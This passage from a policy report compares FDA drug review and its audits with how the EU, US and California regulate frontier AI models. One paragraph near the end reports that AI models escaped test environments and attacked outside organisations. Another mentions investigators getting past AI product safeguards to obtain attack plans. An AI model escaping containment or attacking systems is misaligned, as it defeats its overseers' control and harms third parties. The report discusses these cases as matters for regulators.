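| Unfilled posts under the agreement | 38 | 58 |

The rise in the total is misleading. Most of the increase was at headquarters, where few employees record their hours and the FDA has to estimate how much of their work counts. The figures also cover a financial year that began six months before the cuts, and they count paid leave as time worked. The Office of Executive Programs, which includes the staff who run the drug advisory committees, shrank by about a fifth.

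Reviews did not slow down much at first. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in 2024 and was meeting eight of ten for those received in 2025, including the goals for new molecules. The fee agreement mostly measures lateness, so these early results don't show whether the remaining staff examined the files as carefully. A shortage of reviewers can make reviews less thorough long before it makes them late.

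The cuts also threatened the fees. To stop Congress from replacing public money with industry money, the law lets the FDA collect fees only if it spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million. If public spending had fallen by another $112 million, the agency would have lost the right to collect $1.36 billion in fees. The next agreement would reserve enough fee money to restore staffing to its 2025 level, but even with that money the FDA couldn't quickly replace a statistician with 20 years' experience.

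### Who reviews AI models

Government bodies that examine frontier models are far smaller than the FDA, and taxpayers fund them. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. They included lawyers, economists and administrators, and several of the office's units promote AI research and use rather than check models for dangers. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, has had much less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

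The FDA's drug-review programme has around 50 times the British institute's technical staff, but it also reviews many more products. At the FDA's average of nearly four staff-years for a new drug, 100 specialists could review about 26 products a year if they did nothing else. A few companies make nearly all the frontier models, so on staff numbers alone the British institute doesn't look far too small for the job.

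The comparison makes the AI bodies look better off than they are, though. An FDA statistician mostly checks trials that a company has already run, using long-established methods. AI evaluators often have to invent the test, build the software to run it and work out what the result means, and they have much less time before the next model appears. A few also need expertise outside AI, since judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires a biologist.

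### Making AI developers pay

Fees on developers could pay for more staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the FDA as a model for AI oversight in 2023 and suggested industry fees as one source of funding. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income to fund their supervision. A similar levy on AI developers would raise far more than these AI bodies' current budgets if it applied to the largest technology companies.

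The American experience with drug regulation suggests keeping such a levy separate from negotiations over how the review works. Lawmakers could set the rate, pool the money and give the reviewers a budget that doesn't depend on how quickly they finish. This would be better than letting each developer choose and pay its own evaluator, because an evaluator who writes an unwelcome report may lose the next contract.

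Pooling fees works less well when few companies pay. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 products in 2025, so no single company could do much damage by refusing to pay. An AI levy might depend on five or six companies with the legal resources to challenge it. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees under the Digital Services Act, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting them because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

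More money would also help with recruitment, but only up to a point. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but a small fraction of what a leading AI company may offer an experienced researcher in pay and shares. Some people accept the lower pay because they think the work matters. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had come from OpenAI.

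People like Irving and Christiano know how developers train and test their models, which outsiders can't easily learn from published papers. They may also have friends, shares or future job prospects at the companies they examine. The FDA can recruit from hundreds of universities and hospitals, and a reviewer who leaves can return to one. People can gain experience building frontier models at only a handful of companies, all of them under review. A government can make new staff sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two. If it also barred them from later working for any company they had reviewed, many would have to give up their careers to take the job.

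## Auditing the regulator

If an AI evaluator judged a former employer leniently, or a drug reviewer met a company dozens of times without keeping minutes, the public summary would probably not mention it. An auditor might find out, because auditors can read a regulator's internal records as well as the company's file.

### Who can look inside

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal programmes for Congress. Large federal departments also have inspectors general, who investigate them from within. In the EU, the European Court of Auditors checks whether EU bodies spend money lawfully and get results for it, while the European Ombudsman investigates complaints about how they treat people.

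| Auditor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Most records of federal agencies | Its findings, without trade secrets or classified material |
| Inspector general | The department's records, plus company documents it subpoenas | Its findings, with confidential passages removed |
| Congressional committee | Whatever it obtains from the agency or the company by request or subpoena | Largely what the committee's majority chooses |
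| European Court of Auditors | Any document it needs to audit an EU body | Its findings, with the EU body's reply |
| European Ombudsman | The EU body's file on the matter, including confidential papers | Its decision, but not the confidential papers |

None of the five can overturn a drug approval or force a regulator to accept a recommendation.

GAO can start an evaluation itself, and it must do one if either house of Congress or the responsible committee asks. *General Duties and Powers* (2023), in the U.S. Code, lets it sue an agency that withholds records. It cannot sue over records of activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence, or over records that another law specifically keeps from it. The President or the budget director can also block a suit over records of some internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's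 work.

GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff. It usually shows the agency a draft, and the final report must explain any significant change GAO made in response to the agency's comments. Outsiders cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get the papers behind an audit because GAO is exempt, although the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) commits it to following the spirit of the act.

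Inspectors general are closer to the agencies they examine, but the President can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the health department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### Congress and aducanumab

The most thorough recent inquiry into an FDA approval concerned the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm). The agency approved it in June 2021, after two trials had produced conflicting results and an advisory committee had opposed approval. Public Citizen had complained months earlier that the FDA was working too closely with the drug's maker, Biogen, and the agency had begun an internal review. Less than three weeks after the approval, two U.S. House committees announced their own investigation.

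The committees investigated Aduhelm's approval for 18 months. Their staff held briefings with the FDA and read more than 500,000 pages from the agency and Biogen, including emails, the company's board papers and the FDA's unpublished internal review. The committees published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

Congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. At least 40 were meetings of a joint working group that analysed the trial data before Biogen applied for approval. Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA had no clear record of its informal contacts. One FDA reviewer said that Biogen had kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

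The staff also found out how the FDA and Biogen had written the joint briefing document that confused some members of the advisory committee. In October 2020 the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had drafted into the company's section. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted that the drug worked, had not been invited to the working group since about October 2019. They first learned of the joint document when they received a draft two or three days before their comments were due. The FDA had used such documents nine times before, all for cancer drugs, and its cancer office said it would have hesitated to use one when reviewers disagreed.

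The records also showed what led to the late switch to accelerated approval. The FDA had spent nine months considering ordinary approval. An internal council reacted badly to that idea on 7 April 2021, and three weeks later the agency told Biogen it was considering accelerated approval.

The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested the drug only in people at an early stage. Biogen's staff worried about this, but an internal document said the company had "NO plan to push back". The FDA narrowed the label a month after approval. Even a careful auditor would not have found the company's doubts in the FDA's file.

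The committees' staff recommended that the FDA record all substantive contacts with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs. They also told drug companies to be open with the agency about their doubts and to consider outside experts' assessments when setting prices.

According to Fortune (2022), the FDA said that its job was to interact frequently with companies so that it had enough information to make decisions, and that its internal review had found the staff's work with Biogen appropriate. The review had reached that conclusion about contacts that took place before Biogen applied, but it had also found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document was a mistake given the disagreement among reviewers. Good Morning America reported that the agency told ABC News it had already started making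 changes in line with the recommendations.

Frequent contact between the agency and the company is easy to defend when a disease has few treatments and the data are confusing. Leaving out the people who disagreed is harder to defend, and so is keeping such poor records that the agency could not say how often the two had met.

Democratic majority staff published the report on 29 December 2022, days before Republicans took control of the House, so their committees had little time to follow it up.

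### The inspector general's 24 drugs

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined whether aducanumab was an isolated case. Its first report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in September 2022, covered the trials that companies owe the FDA after an accelerated approval. More than a third of the applications with unfinished trials had passed their original completion dates, four of them by over five years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021. The report made no recommendations.

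The second report, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), covers 24 of 278 accelerated approvals. Investigators chose 10 because interviewees had raised concerns about them and drew the other 14 at random. They read the FDA's administrative file on each drug, which is supposed to document the basis for the decision, and the records of any advisory committee meetings.

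Three approvals in the group of ten worried them: aducanumab, Sarepta's muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and a hormone treatment meant to prevent premature births. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts from its own reviewers or advisers. For aducanumab and eteplirsen, it had also relied on analyses that were not in the companies' original plans.

The clean result for the random group is reassuring, but 14 is a small sample. If one in ten accelerated approvals had similar problems, a random sample of 14 would include none of them about 23 percent of the time.

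Reading several files together also showed how one disputed approval can lead to others. The FDA's review team wanted to reject eteplirsen because it raised levels of a muscle protein too little to suggest a benefit. The head of the drug centre overruled them, and the commissioner upheld the approval. The agency later approved three similar drugs with similar effects. The clinical reviewer for one of them saw no clear evidence that it met the legal standard, but felt bound by the earlier decisions.

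The investigators found records of only five meetings about aducanumab in the year for which Congress had counted at least 40. They had asked for the FDA's files, while the congressional staff had also obtained Biogen's. An auditor who reads only the agency's records will miss much of what the agency failed to write down. Records were poor for other drugs too. Of the 152 meetings the investigators identified across the 24 drugs, about a quarter were mentioned only in passing, with no minutes or summary.

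HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when a council of senior officials, which Congress created in 2022, must advise on a difficult accelerated approval. Possible triggers included a split among reviewers and a company's reliance on unplanned analyses. HHS OIG's other recommendation was that the FDA make sure its files properly document meetings with companies.

The FDA rejected the council proposal. It said involving leaders from other parts of the agency would waste scarce resources, and that an official who had advised on a drug might later be unable to decide an appeal over its withdrawal. The inspector general replied that few drugs would need the council and that the FDA could call on only some of its members, which seems to meet both objections. The FDA agreed with the aim on record-keeping but said the procedures it had already updated were sufficient.

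HHS OIG's web page for the report lists both recommendations as closed on 18 May 2026, with the one on records implemented and the one on the council unimplemented. By then, almost five years had passed since the drug's approval, and Biogen had stopped selling it in 2024.

### Conflicts of interest at four EU agencies

In October 2012, the European Court of Auditors published a comparable audit of how the EMA, EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and the EU's aviation safety agency handled conflicts of interest among their staff, board members and outside experts. The court concluded that none of the four managed these conflicts adequately. The EMA and EFSA had the most developed rules, but both had shortcomings.

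The auditors recommended that the agencies check candidates' interests before appointing them, assess declared interests against clear criteria, and deal properly with staff who leave for industry. They also wanted the agencies to ensure that national authorities working for them managed conflicts of interest.

The auditors examined the agencies' rules and how the agencies applied them, but not whether a conflicted expert had changed the outcome of any assessment. They also had no power to impose their recommendations. The European Parliament has more leverage because it votes every year on whether to approve the agencies' accounts. In May 2012 it postponed approval for the EMA and EFSA, partly over conflicts of interest, and it approved their accounts that October.

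### Why auditors leave the science alone

The inspector general announced in *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that its work would not assess whether any approval was scientifically appropriate. Reassessing a drug properly would require the same kinds of statisticians and physicians that the FDA already struggles to recruit. Auditors who regularly reached their own verdicts on drugs would also become a second regulator, which would itself need auditing.

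An audit of procedure reveals little about whether a drug works. A review with complete minutes could still lead to a bad decision, and a badly run review can rest on a scientific idea that later gains support, as happened with aducanumab. Its approval relied on the disputed theory that removing amyloid slows patients' decline. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, had slowed decline in a large trial, and in 2023 the FDA converted lecanemab's accelerated approval to an ordinary one. Aducanumab's own benefit remains unconfirmed, because Biogen abandoned the trial that was meant to confirm it.

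Auditors are most useful for checking whether a record is complete and whether the public account of a decision matches that record. Checking the calculations requires the participant data and someone who can analyse them.

### Auditing the AI regulators

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so both the Court of Auditors and the Ombudsman can examine it. They could check whether staff read developers' confidential safety reports on time, followed up on gaps and declared their financial interests. Most of these reports are probably commercially confidential, not classified, so auditors could read them under their ordinary duty of secrecy. For information with a higher EU security classification, they would need a security clearance and a reason to see it.

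Neither body appears to have published such an audit by early December 2026. In 2024 the Court of Auditors reported on the Commission's AI investments and coordination, work that mostly predated the AI Office. The Ombudsman has dealt with a request for a risk report that the platform X gave the Commission, but under a different law. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, by August 2028.

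The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). GAO, the department's inspector general and congressional committees could all examine it. Auditors would need clearances to read classified test results, such as those on weapons, but both GAO and inspectors general employ cleared staff.

It is becoming less clear who runs the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Commerce Department's inspector general has no authority over White House staff, who have no inspector general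 of their own.

GAO has also had trouble getting records from the White House. In 2001 it asked for records of an energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney, whose representatives replied that GAO had authority to examine only the group's spending. GAO sued, but a court dismissed the case in 2002, ruling that GAO lacked standing. Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue in 2017, but the White House could still resist. GAO would have a better chance with the White House science office, which Congress created and GAO has examined before.

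Auditors would also need documents that the public lacks. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the centre follows its own rules, and an audit may be the only way to find out.

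In *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, GAO described how its investigators got past the safeguards of four popular AI products and obtained workable plans for attacks. This tested the companies' products, but no public audit of CAISSI's own reviews seems to exist yet. Private evaluators have inspected some AI companies, but they have no right to see the government's records.

Anyone who audits CAISI should ask both the centre and the developers for their records of meetings and test results. GAO might not be able to compel the developers to comply, since it can subpoena a private company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see. The inspector general's subpoena power is broader, and a congressional committee could demand the documents from both sides, as the House committees did with the FDA and Biogen.

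## Confidentiality duties in AI laws

Auditors of an AI regulator can read only what developers have given the regulator and what its staff have written. The European Union, California and a few other American states have laws that specify what developers must tell officials, what they must publish, what they may redact, and what officials must keep secret. The US federal government has only a voluntary framework.

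The FDA has to publish its staff's review of a new drug. Neither the EU nor California requires officials to publish a review of an AI model, so readers depend largely on the developer's own account.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models. They have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it is powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

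Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt. The public gets only a summary of the training content, which is useful mainly to people who want to know whether a company copied their work. By August 2026, many developers had published summaries with little detail or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

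Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The article does not require the developer to publish any of this. A company could discover that its model helps novices make a pathogen, fix the problem, and comply with Article 55 without telling the public.

The AI Office can also ask for more than developers routinely provide. Article 91 lets the European Commission, which the office belongs to, demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the documents are not enough, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. EU officials can therefore run new tests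 on a model, which European drug regulators rarely do with a medicine, but the officials don't have to publish the results.

Article 78 imposes a duty of secrecy on the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and investigations, and public and national security. Some disclosures of trade secrets are exempt, such as those that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The article protects these kinds of information but doesn't declare whole documents secret.

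Officials may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. This limits the damage from a breach of the AI Office's computers, but it could also make later checks harder. Erick Turner's team could identify unpublished antidepressant trials in 2008 partly because the FDA still had its reviews of drugs approved in the 1980s.

### What the Code of Practice adds

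The AI Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

Signatories write two main documents. A framework describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risks in general, and a Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. The AI Office gets the whole Model Report, and the public may get a summary.

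| Subject | Model Report for the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Detailed reasons why they are acceptable, and what would undermine those reasons | High-level results |
| Tests | All relevant results, the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation | No specific requirement |
| Safety and security measures | All of them, with the limitations of the safety measures | High-level description |
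| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow | No specific requirement |
| Next six months | High-level plans for developing the model | No specific requirement |

The five random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering examples. They would probably miss a dangerous behaviour that appears once in a hundred attempts, but the AI Office can ask for more.

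A company must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. Only national security law can justify redactions in the office's copy. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

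Under Measure 10.1 of the code, the company keeps further documents that it hands over only if the AI Office asks. They include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations and the safety measures. The company must keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, which partly makes up for the AI Office's duty to delete its own copies.

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Publication seems necessary to me even though the AI Office has the full report, because outside scientists can notice mistakes that a regulator has missed, as independent reviewers did with the diabetes drug muraglitazar. But the company decides first, and it could argue that the office's access to the full report makes publication unnecessary. It also doesn't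 have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

The company can also remove passages whose publication would weaken its safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require it to mark or explain the gaps. Drug companies, by contrast, have to justify every redaction to Health Canada, and food companies have to convince EFSA that theirs are justified. The AI Office could easily compare a published summary with the full report, but the code doesn't require it to do so or to tell anyone what it finds.

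Another part of the code helps outside researchers more. After releasing a model, signatories must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If evaluators follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing sooner would, for example, materially increase the risk. Evaluators can therefore publish evidence that doesn't depend on the company's summary. The company still chooses who gets access, but it must publish its selection criteria.

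### The first months of enforcement

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than that title suggests.

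The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a spokesman told Borak (2026). Euractiv reports that these companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about safety. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

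Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies. She said some had not received the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Relying on informal talks may be efficient, but the FDA's contacts with Biogen over aducanumab show that it is also risky. A formal request at least leaves a written question and an answer that an auditor can find later.

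The requests followed several incidents in the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Under the Code of Practice, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

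*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post. The AI Office does not have to publish incident reports, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company reported on time.

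In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the breaches. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the new rules. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

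By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The AI Act's exemption for research may make this difficult for the Commission, because the breaches happened during tests. It could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

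Some campaigners doubt that the AI Office can check what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff members work on AI safety.

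### Who may read a case file

If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the AI Act, the company needs to see the evidence. That evidence may include rivals' confidential documents, so the Commission has to let the company defend itself without revealing other companies' secrets.

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on this for some AI systems. They cover systems built into very large online platforms and systems whose developer also made the underlying model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The accused company could see the file only through outside advisers. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

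The draft implements articles that EU lawmakers added to the AI Act in July. It covers AI systems, such as a chatbot inside a social network, but not the Model Reports that developers submit for the models themselves. It also gives journalists and scientists no way to read a file, so they have to use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

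California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Each time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The EU's code requires a public safety document only if publication is necessary.

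The rule on redactions is also better, because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether the company considers it dangerous to disclose or only commercially valuable. A developer may remove passages to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

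Nobody has to approve these redactions before publication, though, and the law does not give officials an express right to see the unredacted version on demand. The attorney general could try to obtain it in an investigation. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 also covers risks from models that a company uses internally, which the public may not know exist. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model months before its release, whereas an EU Model Report is due only when the model goes on the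 market. But the company writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to test the model.

SB 53 exempts these summaries from public-records requests, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers. The exemption protects dangerous details and spares officials the page-by-page redaction that the FDA has to do, but it also covers harmless pages. The state can share the reports with the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies.

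From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information on critical safety incidents. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office may have to choose between a report too vague to be useful and one that lets readers identify the developer. Anonymising would be easier for car crashes, where thousands of cases can hide any one company.

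The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes the best case for SB 53. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. Officials collect evidence that lawmakers can use later, instead of setting detailed rules that may soon be out of date. For now, California relies much more on trust than on verification, and the report says the state needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

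New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks, as in California, but they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee the developers and publish annual reports. The office could provide independent public assessments if it goes beyond repeating what the companies have filed.

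### X's risk report

No EU court has ruled on access to a Model Report. The closest precedent is a dispute over the social network X under the Digital Services Act. Each year, very large platforms must assess risks such as the spread of illegal content, give the Commission a report, and publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit. They may remove confidential information from the published version.

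The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023, and a journalist asked for it less than two weeks later. In November the Commission refused, to protect X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X. It confirmed its refusal in June 2024, adding the investigation as a reason. It also relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure, so it did not examine which parts of the report it could release.

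The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the report. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed, but the journalist thought X had removed key parts. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had blacked out. The Commission declined. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May with a finding of maladministration, more than two and a half years after the request.

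EU courts have accepted presumptions against disclosure for files on mergers, state aid and some other investigations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the laws on these procedures restrict access to the file and bind the Commission to secrecy, so opening the file to the public under the access law would defeat their purpose. The Commission argued that the same was true of the Digital Services Act, because only the parties under investigation have a right to see the file. It also feared that platforms would stop cooperating, and that public reactions to a risk report might interfere with the auditors.

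Anjinho, the Ombudsman, replied that the law requires platforms to publish their risk reports even during an investigation, so X could not expect the whole report to stay secret. Platforms also have to cooperate whether or not they trust the Commission, because it can fine them. This seems right, and the Commission's later arguments were even weaker. It said that if X did not reply to a consultation, the Commission would have to judge for itself which information was sensitive. Anjinho answered that, by this reasoning, no institution could ever release a document written by somebody else.

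The Commission also called the wish to scrutinise X a private interest. The journalist objected that if the Commission always refused such requests, no outsider could challenge the redactions platforms make to their own reports. The Commission said it had not contested X's redactions, but it did not publish its assessment of them.

### Would the presumption cover Model Reports?

The Commission would have a better case for withholding Model Reports than it had for X's report. Anjinho relied mainly on the platforms' duty to publish, and AI developers have no such duty for the full Model Report. Model Reports also contain more dangerous material, and if an official releases it by mistake, the release can't be undone. A sample answer from a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of a company's security could help someone steal its model.

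The Code of Practice is voluntary, too. A company that fears disclosure could leave the code and prove its compliance another way, perhaps with a less informative document. The AI Office could still demand information under Article 91, but it would have to know what to ask for, whereas it may learn from the Model Report about problems it hadn't thought of.

Even so, not every page of every report is necessarily sensitive. The code lets a company submit its Model Report through a publicly accessible link, so it evidently allows for companies that publish everything. Parts of a report may also repeat what the company has already published in its system card.

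The lack of a duty to publish does not settle whether a file is presumed confidential. Drug companies had no general duty to publish their study reports when PTC went to court, yet the General Court rejected a presumption of confidentiality, although the Court of Justice later left the question open. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect certain kinds of information, which they can do by redacting it.

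The Commission also can't claim that reviewing Model Reports individually would be impossible. The EMA examines drug documents one by one, and the AI Office deals with only a few developers and has to read their Model Reports anyway. Its specialists should be able to recognise dangerous passages, and they can ask the developer about the rest.

I think a presumption would be reasonable for a Model Report that is evidence in an open investigation, but hard to justify for one that the AI Office has only received and read. X's case shows that the Commission can open an investigation after somebody has requested a document, then cite that investigation as a reason to refuse the request. Anyone who now requests OpenAI's or Anthropic's Model Reports could run into the same problem.

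An individual examination might still result in many redactions. The test samples, security measures and company's plans would probably be withheld, in many cases rightly. The most useful part to release would be the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Outsiders could then compare them with the system card and see whether the company had been equally frank with the regulator and the public.

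The EU courts may influence the answer before anyone sues over a Model Report. In 2024 the Commission adopted detailed access rules that allow a presumption for documents in procedures under the Digital Services Act. When Anjinho made her recommendation in November 2025, two challenges to those rules were before the General Court, one brought by the environmental group ClientEarth. If the court strikes the rules down, the Commission will find it much harder to defend a similar presumption for AI.

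## Frontier AI reviews conducted in confidence so far

The journalist in the dispute over X's risk report knew what the law required the report to cover, but outsiders are still trying to obtain the rules under which the US government reviews AI models. They know more about reviews by the UK AI Security Institute and by evaluators that developers choose, both of which publish some of their findings.

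### The unpublished American framework

The White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models around 1 August 2026, following President Trump's June executive order. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of a model and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself was not classified in August, but the White House would not disclose it.

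Drug review is more open than the American AI review because the FDA publishes the standards a drug has to meet. When the agency rejected the cell therapy deramiocel, critics could argue about the decision because they knew what the company had failed to show. If a developer announces that its model has been through the AI review, outsiders can't tell what it had to do to pass or whether it could have failed.

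The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and on 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's main complaint, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress. This may overstate the scheme's power, since it is voluntary. But Allen also says the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and a company that fears retaliation may not feel free to refuse a review.

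The first records arrived within two weeks. Nearly everything in the 132 pages was redacted except the names of two White House technology officials, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four things: the framework's text, the terms for companies taking part in a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents that identify "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

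On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did provide an index that describes each record and gives the grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

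| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 27 emails and a letter telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a model before release | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential commercial information |

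Outsiders learned from the index itself that the government tells developers which partners may use a model early, and that the only record the government could find about its legal authority was a draft order. The index listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

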